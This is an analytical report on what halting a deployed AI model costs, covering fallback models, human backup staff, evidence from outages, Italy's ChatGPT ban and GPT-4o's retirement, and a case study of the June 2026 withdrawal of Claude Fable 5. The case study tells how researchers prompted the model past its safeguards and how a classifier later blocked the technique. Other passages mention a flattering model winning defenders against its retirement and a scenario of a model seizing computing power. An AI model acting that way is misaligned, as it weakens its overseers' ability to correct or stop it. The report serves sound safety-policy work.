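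A shared cloud provider is one such cause. Microsoft sells both OpenAI's models and Claude, and a fault in its login system could cut off customers who buy them both through Microsoft. A gateway that chooses between providers creates the same problem if it fails.

Models can also share flaws, most likely within one developer's family of models but also across developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the shared flaws, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Better evidence comes from studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)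 cites these studies as a reason not to measure diversity by counting providers.

The third shared cause is the halt itself, because customers of the halted model may all switch to its rivals at once. Suppose two companies of equal size each run at 80% of capacity. One halts its main model, and half of its traffic moves to the other, which now faces demand of 120% of its capacity. One request in six fails, including requests from the second company's regular customers.

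Software that keeps retrying makes this worse. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, ran 100 agents at once through a gateway, and a brief fault made all of them retry at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries hit the provider's rate limit, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. The standard remedy is for each agent to wait longer after every failure and to add a random delay. This spreads the requests out but does not add capacity. A customer that needs a guarantee has to reserve capacity with the second provider and pay for it even in months when nothing goes wrong.

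### How well applications survive the switch

Prompts often work on a new model with little change. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month, mostly for contact-centre staff. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models, and rewriting it brought no clear improvement. The output format caused more trouble, as two of the 11 candidate models could not reliably produce the structured answers that Verint's software expects, and a third needed extra examples in its prompt. Only one of the final five was available in every region Verint serves, and that model could not process files, so Verint chose two models.

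Prompt wording tuned for one model is less helpful after a move to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on ten others and found that they lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with each model's ordinary prompt. A small average drop can still include complete failures. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked on one model, then tried them on five others. The prompts shortened for two of the models scored 97% and 89% on average when moved, but the one shortened for a Qwen model worked on none of the five. A company that trims its prompts to save money may therefore make them harder to move.

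Changing models in the middle of a conversation has mixed effects. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one of nine models start a conversation and another write the last reply. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the switch changed the success rate by between -8 and +13 percentage points, compared with a conversation that the second model had written alone. Most gains occurred when a weak model followed a stronger one. Switching within the GPT-5 family affected results on this test but made almost no difference on a second test, which involved answering questions about a text. Performance can therefore change even when the substitute comes from the same developer. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a proposed substitute to find risky pairs in advance.

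The substitute model also needs the earlier messages. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports that, in 750 simulated failures, the substitute recalled a fact from earlier in the conversation 99.2% of the time when the gateway forwarded every message, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest one. Forwarding only the latest message is a weak baseline, since many applications already send the full history with each request. Both researchers also work for a company with its own gateway. But forwarding too little is an easy mistake to make, and it goes unnoticed because every request appears to succeed.

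Agents can still perform fairly well after a change of model if their designers have set out the steps in advance. Workflows from the system in *FlowScout* (2026) kept about 91% of their original scores with different tools and models. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports smaller effects in a test that put agents under pressure, where changing the model shifted the compliance rate by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The smallest shift was within the normal variation between runs.

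These results come from people who had prepared a substitute and were measuring it, but most programmers in Kim's study had not prepared one. Kim collected changes to open-source software on GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models, and estimates that 82% of the moves to a new model came after the old one had shut down. Only 9% of those late moves came within a week of the shutdown. In 94% of cases the programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code, and in only 3% of cases the software already used a layer that could direct requests elsewhere.

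Not all of these applications were broken in the meantime. Only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to a live product, and some of the others may have been to software that few people used. Large businesses are probably better prepared than the average open-source project. But most of these developers had at least two months' notice, and a safety halt may happen without warning.

The amount of new code a repair needs depends on how the application uses its model. An application that only sends prompts typically needed six new lines, one with agents or tools needed 63, and one built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the extra training does not carry over to a new model. Some applications hid the failure, including one for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was gone.

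### Switching off tools and autonomous action

If the problem is a model's actions, the developer or customer can keep it running but remove its ability to act. An agent that issues refunds would then only draft them, and an employee would approve each one. A milder restriction lets the agent read records but not change them. This keeps more of the agent's usefulness, but an agent with access to both private data and the internet can still leak the data.

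The customer has to build this mode in advance. It needs a queue for proposed actions, a screen that gives reviewers enough information to judge them, and staff to do the reviewing. If an agent handles 600 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them takes 20 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers who fall behind will start to approve refunds without reading them. Overnight jobs stop unless a reviewer works at night.

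This mode suits agents that exceed their instructions, but it would have done little about the flattering GPT-4o.

### Exemptions for safety-critical customers

An allowlist can keep the model running for hospitals and emergency services, where a sudden halt might itself endanger people. The developer has to verify these customers in advance and keep separate servers running for them when the rest stop. Anthropic already runs verification programmes that give cybersecurity and life-science organisations looser safeguards. Organisations qualify for those programmes because they have a legitimate need for sensitive help, not because of how much losing the model would harm them.

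Exempting a customer from a halt can leave the fault running where a mistake does the most damage, so whether an exemption makes sense depends on the fault. Suppose a hospital would lose $20,000 an hour without the model, and there is a 10% chance that the model is giving dangerous medical advice, which would do $500,000 of harm an hour there. The expected harm is $50,000 an hour, more than the hospital would lose in a halt, so the model should be halted there too. If the fault is instead that the model helps users design weapons, the hospital's staff are unlikely to exploit it, and an exemption makes sense as long as outsiders cannot use the hospital's account.

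The return of Anthropic's models in June followed the second pattern. The concern was misuse. A group of US organisations regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer cybersecurity safeguards, after the government approved this on 26 June, and the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July. If the fault were in the model's own answers, an exempt customer would need another safeguard, such as a doctor who checks every recommendation, and an older model may then serve it just as well.

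### Returning the work to people

People are the only substitute that does not depend on any model. Staff need written procedures, a way to reach records without the AI, and enough practice to do the job at short notice. The company also has to decide beforehand which work to drop, because it will rarely have enough people for all of it.

Suppose a call centre gets 10,000 calls a day. An AI system handles 8,000, and 100 employees handle the other 2,000, or 20 each. If the AI system is halted, the company would need 500 employees to answer every call. Its 100 employees can answer only a fifth of them, so the company has to pick out the urgent ones. If the AI system also sorted the calls, the company needs another way to sort them.

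Verint's service is in a better position because it mainly supplies answers to contact-centre staff while they speak to customers. If the model went offline, staff could search the source documents themselves. Calls would take longer and queues would grow, but each caller would still reach someone who could help.

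## How dependence raises the cost of a halt

Few people relied on the chatbot Tay or the science model Galactica when their developers withdrew them within days of launch. O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawals to become harder as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators may then press the developer to leave it running.

What a halt costs depends on how people rely on the model.

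| What relies on the model | When a halt starts to hurt | What would end the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that send it requests | Within seconds | Another model, sometimes with new code |
| Workflows rebuilt around agents | Within hours | A substitute that can run the agents, or a return to older methods |
| Companies that no longer keep the skills or staff | When the work can no longer wait | Training and hiring, which may take months |
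| People attached to its personality | At once | For some users, only the same model |
| The developer's revenue and engineering | Within days | Customers' return, or their move to its other models |

After a halt, a software company can often repair an application by changing the model name to switch to another model, but this does not bring back employees whom a customer let go because an agent had taken over their work.

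### Workflows, skills and staff

The evaluation organisation METR discovered how much programmers had come to rely on AI when it tried to measure how much time AI saved them. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Recruitment was harder than for an earlier study because more developers refused to do half their work without AI, and probably also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

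For the tasks that remained, AI saved an estimated 18% of the time for developers from the earlier study and 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error include no saving. These averages probably understate how much a halt would slow developers, because people expected AI to help most with the missing tasks. One developer described avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others told METR that they now attempted different kinds of work because agents were good at it. A halt could leave them in the middle of projects they would never have started without AI.

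*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work without language models for four days. They postponed or abandoned tasks and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. An English teacher spent so much longer searching for material that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. All ten said that using language models had held back their skills, and a junior programmer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some participants also benefited from the break, because they got better help from other people than they had been getting from the models, and some understood their own work better.

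The group was small and chosen partly for its dependence, and nobody tested whether the participants' skills had declined. They also knew that the models would be back in four days. One admitted afterwards that she had been putting things off until the study ended, which is sensible during a short interruption but not during one of unknown length.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT over seven days, with a follow-up a month later. The students who used ChatGPT were more creative while they had it, but that gain disappeared when they lost the tool, although their ideas remained more alike.

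Halting an AI model can leave a company short of staff if it planned its staffing around the model, even if its employees work as well as they did before they had it. Suppose ten employees with AI do work that used to take twenty. Without the AI, they could do only half of it. Hiring another ten people would take months, and few would accept a job that might end when the model came back.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

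Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later. The ban was sudden and unrelated to Italians' productivity, so economists could compare how productivity changed in Italy and in similar countries over the same period. Two groups did this using programmers' public activity on GitHub and got different results.

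Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall, Italians were no less likely to produce something on a given day, but they closed fewer issues (reported bugs or requests for changes). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the average. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or that it had distracted them.

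*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it and for four weeks afterwards. It found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. Adoption of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities that share knowledge, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6%. Novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT in this study, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices worked better without it.

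Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time, since programmers design, write and test software in cycles longer than four days. This is plausible, because a programmer who loses a tool on Monday may still have last week's work to finish. But the studies also used different comparison countries and different measures of output, so we cannot use the gap between their results to estimate how fast the cost of a halt grows.

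The 6.4% average also includes programmers who did not use ChatGPT. If a quarter of the programmers relied on it and the ban did not affect the rest, that quarter would have lost about 26% of their output.

Italians could also get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub's Copilot also remained available throughout. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such workarounds had distorted their results and concluded that the effect was small. A virtual private network would not get around a halt by the developer, because the model would be off everywhere.

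ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began, and few companies could have reorganised their staff around it. The ban is therefore better evidence about losing a useful new tool than about losing one that runs part of a business.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. An earlier version of the research, as summarized by the investment firm Mirova, found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban than those of similar European companies. That gap doesn't measure the cost of a month without ChatGPT, because share prices reflect profits expected over many years, and investors may have feared a lasting ban or stricter rules.

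### What ChatGPT outages show

Outages offer a similar test because they also happen without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. They used eight outages of 18 minutes to four hours during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Their university has published two figures for the fall, about 6% of average volume (Lee, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*) and about 10% (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*).

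As Chong explains, trading did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The effect was larger for companies that had just released news and for those held by short-term institutional investors. Delay matters most in these cases, because the price may move while an investor spends an extra hour reading a company's accounts.

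*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined trading by individual investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. These investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, but prices became about 9% less volatile and trading became slightly cheaper. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many small investors similar views at the same time, so they overreact together.

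By contrast, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took longer to absorb new information during outages. Both findings can be true, since a market can be calmer and slower at once, but together they make it hard to tell whether the drop in trading hurt anyone except the traders. A developer may therefore overestimate the harm from a halt if it judges by the drop in activity.

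These studies are good evidence that people use ChatGPT for paid work and notice within an hour when it stops, but they are much weaker evidence about a halt lasting weeks. People can wait out a short outage. Someone with a report due on Friday can still finish it after losing two hours on Tuesday, but not after losing two weeks, so the harm per day may rise as deadlines pass. It may then fall as people find substitutes or relearn old methods. Customers won't hire staff or rewrite software because of an outage that will probably end within hours, but a halt with no return date forces them to decide whether to do so.

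When a model is unavailable, some people quickly look for alternatives, which are not always safe. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* discusses a 34-hour outage and warns that employees may turn to AI tools their company has not approved, or fall for a fraudulent message that promises to restore their access. A long halt would give fraudsters more time to deceive employees, so companies should probably tell staff which substitute to use before they start looking for one.

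### The retirement of GPT-4o

Personal attachment to a model affected OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days, amid complaints and cancelled subscriptions, according to Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

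The protesters had different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". In comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user described crying all morning over the loss of a friend, while an English-speaking user found the new model's reasoning worse and wanted a choice.

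A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified roughly 57,000 posts. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, about 11% concerned the campaign itself, and about 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance. People also complained about short notice and replacements that were not ready. The posts came only from people who cared enough to write them, so they explain the protest but do not show how many users shared its aims.

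In 2026 OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced on 29 January that the model would leave on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

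Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the model remained available through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users prepared for the loss by building their own versions.

The first attempt shows that users can get a withdrawal reversed in less than a week. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to make way for a newer product, and had not called it too dangerous to run. Restoring it took some computing power and caused the company some embarrassment. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model for harming people, restoring it under pressure would have been much harder to defend, and many users might not have asked for it back. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would reverse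 a safety halt.

The February withdrawal is better evidence about what makes a withdrawal last. By then, users had had six months to adjust, the replacements had improved, and most people had already switched. A safety halt would probably look more like the August removal, with no notice and a substitute that many people disliked. The developer would have a better reason, but would have to explain it quickly and convincingly to people who had seen nothing wrong with the model.

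Halting a model could be especially difficult if users like the fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. A chatbot that flatters people gains defenders without having to plan it, and the users it harms most may be among them. OpenAI avoided this problem in April 2025 by rolling back a sycophantic update within days, before many people could grow attached to it.

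### The developer's revenue and engineers

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is $137 million a day. A complete stop would put all of that revenue at risk, but halting one model would cost far less. The table assumes that the halted model brings in a fifth of revenue and that four-fifths of its use moves to the company's other models at the same price.

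| Length of halt | Revenue forgone if every model stops | Revenue forgone if one model stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $137 million | $5.5 million |
| 3 days | $411 million | $16 million |
| 19 days | $2.6 billion | $104 million |

The figures for a complete stop are upper limits on the immediate loss. Customers who pay per request would stop paying at once, but subscribers have usually paid for the month already, so OpenAI would lose their money only if it gave refunds or they cancelled.

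Losing customers permanently could cost a developer more than the halt itself. If a halt drove away customers who provide 2% of revenue, OpenAI would lose $1 billion over the following year, or a week's revenue. A commentator quoted by Built In expects a slightly weaker AI that stays online 99.9% of the time to win more users than a better one that fails during working hours. A developer may fear losing customers even when a halt is short, and it cannot know in advance how many will leave.

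Developers also use their own models. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If Anthropic had to stop using Claude internally, the engineers finding and repairing the fault would work more slowly, just when customers most wanted a quick repair. They could still write code by hand, but they would have to understand a lot of code that no person had written.

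A developer that halts a model for customers can still keep a private copy running for its own staff, or give its engineers an older model. Whether the staff should use the suspect model depends on the fault. If the model has become too eager to please, it can probably still help find a bug, as long as someone checks its work. But it should not help investigate itself if it may have deceived its developers.

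Sometimes the developer does not get to choose whether its own staff keep access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order also barred the company's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A sensible precaution would be to have engineers occasionally repair a practice fault using only an older model, or none, so that the company knows how much longer repairs take without the newest one.

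### Can a model become too widely used to stop?

An extension of O'Brien and colleagues' worry is that a model can become too widely used to stop. Each new customer makes a halt more expensive, so the developer waits for stronger evidence before acting. Customers notice that the developer never halts anything, so they stop paying for fallbacks they do not expect to need, which makes a halt more expensive still. Similarly, banks take larger risks when they expect a government rescue.

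But wider use also increases the harm a faulty model does. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. If the number of users doubles and their behavior stays the same, the harm and the cost of a halt both double, so under the halting rule the developer needs no more evidence to justify a halt than before.

The rule demands more evidence only when the cost of a halt grows faster than the harm. This can happen when existing customers rely more heavily on the model, for example by giving up the staff who used to do the work. It can also happen when the danger comes from a few people. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen may do as much damage whether it has ten million other users or a billion, but each additional user raises the cost of a halt. The claim is therefore more convincing for catastrophic misuse than for everyday faults. This is a problem because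 waiting is most dangerous in cases of catastrophic misuse.

A developer may rarely have to stop all its models. Anthropic's other models kept running in June when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A partial halt works well if only one model has the fault, but the halt may have to be much larger if the company's recent models share it.

Customers can also turn to other companies. According to Lee, Cheng considers the fear that one tool's outage could shut down the stock market "unwarranted because competing tools are available", since large financial institutions already use several. But smaller customers are less likely to have a second contract ready, and a rival may not have enough spare capacity for all of them.

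Anthropic's published uptime in 2026 implied several hours of downtime a month, and its customers evidently put up with it. But they tolerate outages partly because they expect them to end soon, so their patience over an afternoon is weak evidence of how they would cope with a three-week outage.

These replies defeat the claim for a single model with a good substitute, which a developer can reasonably halt on fairly weak evidence. The replies are much weaker when the halt covers all of one company's models, or several companies' models that share a flaw. Such a halt would still be technically possible, but nobody has tried one on this scale. The people deciding would face enormous losses with little idea of how long they would last.

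### Insurance and agreements between competitors

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the cost of withdrawing a model through a mutual insurance club, like those shipowners use to cover one another's large losses. Each member would pay into a fund, which would repay part of what a member lost when it had to withdraw a model.

Insurance of this kind could change how sure a developer must be of a fault before it halts a model. In the earlier example, a developer that counted only its own losses waited until it was 40% sure, although 10% would have been right for society. If a club repaid three-quarters of the developer's losses from the halt, the developer's threshold would fall to 10%. Making the developer liable for 20% of the harm instead of 5% would have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues also mention penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous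 model promptly.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an insurance payment for companies that are "required to pull a model". If that meant only an order from a regulator, a developer would be paid for waiting for the order but not for acting early on its own evidence. If the club also covered voluntary halts, members might be tempted to describe an ordinary outage or an unprofitable model as a safety problem. The club would need independent experts to examine each claim, and members would have to show them sensitive evidence about their models.

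A small club would also struggle to cover losses from a flaw that several members shared. Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance a year of losing $500 million in a halt. The expected cost is $150 million a year, or $25 million each, which such companies could easily afford. If one newly discovered flaw forced all six to halt at once, they would lose $3 billion, or 20 years of contributions. Shipowners' losses are less connected, because one ship's accident seldom damages many others.

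Insurance would not stop rivals from taking a cautious company's customers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that halts a model is at a disadvantage to less careful competitors, at least until something goes badly wrong. They recommend that companies use existing industry bodies to work out a common response. In their scenario of a model that seizes computing power, the developer shares what it has learned and urges competitors to deny internet access to any existing model that cost more than 70% as much to train as the faulty one. It also urges them not to release new models above that threshold until suitable tests exist.

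An agreement like this could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts competitors from jointly limiting what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

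The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning competitors about a flaw is probably the safest form of cooperation, because each company remains free to decide how to respond. A promise not to recruit a halted company's customers would remove much of the penalty for halting, but dividing up customers is one of the things antitrust law most clearly forbids. A joint halt would be legally risky without a government order or clear guidance, even if every company had good evidence of danger.

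Developers might find it easier to agree on spare capacity. Two companies could each promise to serve some of the other's most critical customers during a halt, at the normal price. A regulator would have less reason to object because the arrangement would keep more service available, though the companies would still need legal advice before discussing customers or prices. The harder problem may be commercial, since a hospital that uses a rival's service for three weeks may decide to stay with it.

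## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, for all customers worldwide. The model had been on sale for three days. Anthropic withdrew it because a US government order had restricted foreign nationals' access and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign. It did not consider the model too dangerous to run.

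Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company said the government had approved the launch (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

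### The day of the order

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and distributes its models, but it could have withdrawn Fable 5 only from its own cloud.

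Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic left both models running.

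At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. He did not order a shutdown, and in principle Anthropic could have gone on serving Americans while it applied for licences to serve anyone else.

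Users lost access at about 10 pm, around four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Talks with officials may have taken up part of that time, so the technical work may have taken much less.

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 to comply with the law, so its refusal to do so voluntarily earlier that day is better evidence of its own willingness to halt a model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. In public, the company objected to the government's evidence and procedure, and did not cite uptime or its contracts. Its commercial terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and disclaim liability for suspensions, so even a voluntary pause would probably have exposed it to few claims.

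A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Nobody can verify that claim, and the source had an interest in defending the order. With hindsight, a weekend's pause to study Amazon's report would have disrupted customers far less than a halt of nearly 19 days. Anthropic may have feared the precedent, since a pause would have suggested that a single narrow jailbreak was enough to take a model off the market.

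The government forced the decision, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its own staff found a danger they believed was serious.

### Why everyone lost access

A developer may know a user's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality. Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, according to Axios. Blocking more countries would not have satisfied the order, which also covered a Canadian working in Seattle. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

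Even a fairly accurate nationality check would have left the company at legal risk. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign nationals, and the developer can classify people correctly 99% of the time. The check would leave 600,000 foreign nationals with access and cut off 400,000 Americans. A complete halt would cut off all 40 million Americans, but no foreign nationals would keep access. A company that has only a few hours to decide and could face criminal penalties has a strong reason to choose the complete halt.

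Business customers made the problem harder because a company that sends API requests may have employees and users of many nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that they might have to control who could reach a restricted model through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passed prompts to it. An American company could breach the rules if a foreign contractor used company sales software that called Fable 5.

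Anthropic could prepare for another such order by collecting proof of nationality from every user. But it would then have to hold a lot of sensitive information for a rare event, and many people would reasonably refuse to provide it.

The halt also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, while it was evaluating the safety of the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A developer that planned its own halt could easily keep such testers connected, because it knows who they are. Anthropic could not do this because the order also covered foreign testers.

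### How the models came back

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove says the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not extend to Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could meet the new terms because it now only had to identify which organisation was using the model.

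On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

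| Measure | What Anthropic had to know about a request | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| The order as Lutnick wrote it | The user's nationality and location | Foreign nationals and users abroad |
| The halt of 12 June | Which model it was for | Everyone |
| The Mythos 5 exemption of 26 June | Which organisation sent it | Everyone not on the list |
| The classifier, from 1 July | What it asked the model to do | Nobody, though some harmless requests got the older model |

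A developer can narrow a halt only by using information it has when a request arrives. The order depended on a fact that Anthropic did not have, so the halt covered far more people than the government had named. Before settling on an order's wording, a regulator that wants a narrow halt should therefore ask the developer what it can check. Here, asking would probably have led to a list of organisations or a filter much sooner, although Anthropic would still have needed time to train the filter.

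The filter was workable because the government was worried about misuse. Exploiting the jailbreak required a recognisable kind of request, which a classifier could look for. A model that deceived or flattered its users might do so in reply to almost any request, so a classifier of this kind would have little to look for. For faults like those, the developer might have to keep the model off while retraining it or restoring an earlier version.

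### What customers lost

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Anthropic was not a party to the case, and its terms would have made a claim against it difficult.

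Legion probably overstated its loss. It had used Fable 5 for at most three days, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so it lost only the newer model's advantage over its predecessor. The halt was worldwide, so every competitor that used Fable 5 lost it too, which weakens Legion's argument that it could never regain competitive ground lost during the suspension. A halt limited to foreign nationals would arguably have hurt Legion more, because rivals with all-American teams would have kept the model. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which presumably left the court with little urgent to decide.

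Customers had had the model for only three days, so the June halt is weak evidence of how much harm withdrawing an established model would cause. It is even weaker evidence of the harm from halting all of a developer's models at once.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers whose software called Fable 5 to search for indirect references to the model, such as a setting that automatically selects the latest version, and to check whether an outside supplier could still be sending their requests to it. Customers moving to Opus 4.8 might also need a new review if they had promised their own clients a particular way of handling data, or if their industry required them to validate a new model. The firm suggested recording when access ended and which substitute took over, which would let a company that later found errors in its work tell which model had produced them.

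Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, described partial refunds for subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. Its account relied on user reports and press coverage, and the site advised people to confirm the offer with Anthropic before cancelling, because the company's standard policy was not to give refunds.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July. After that, they would have to pay for their usage. The included period was shorter than the one offered at launch, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic moved the deadline to 12 July after complaints. The allowance eventually ran until 19 July, according to an Anthropic support page.

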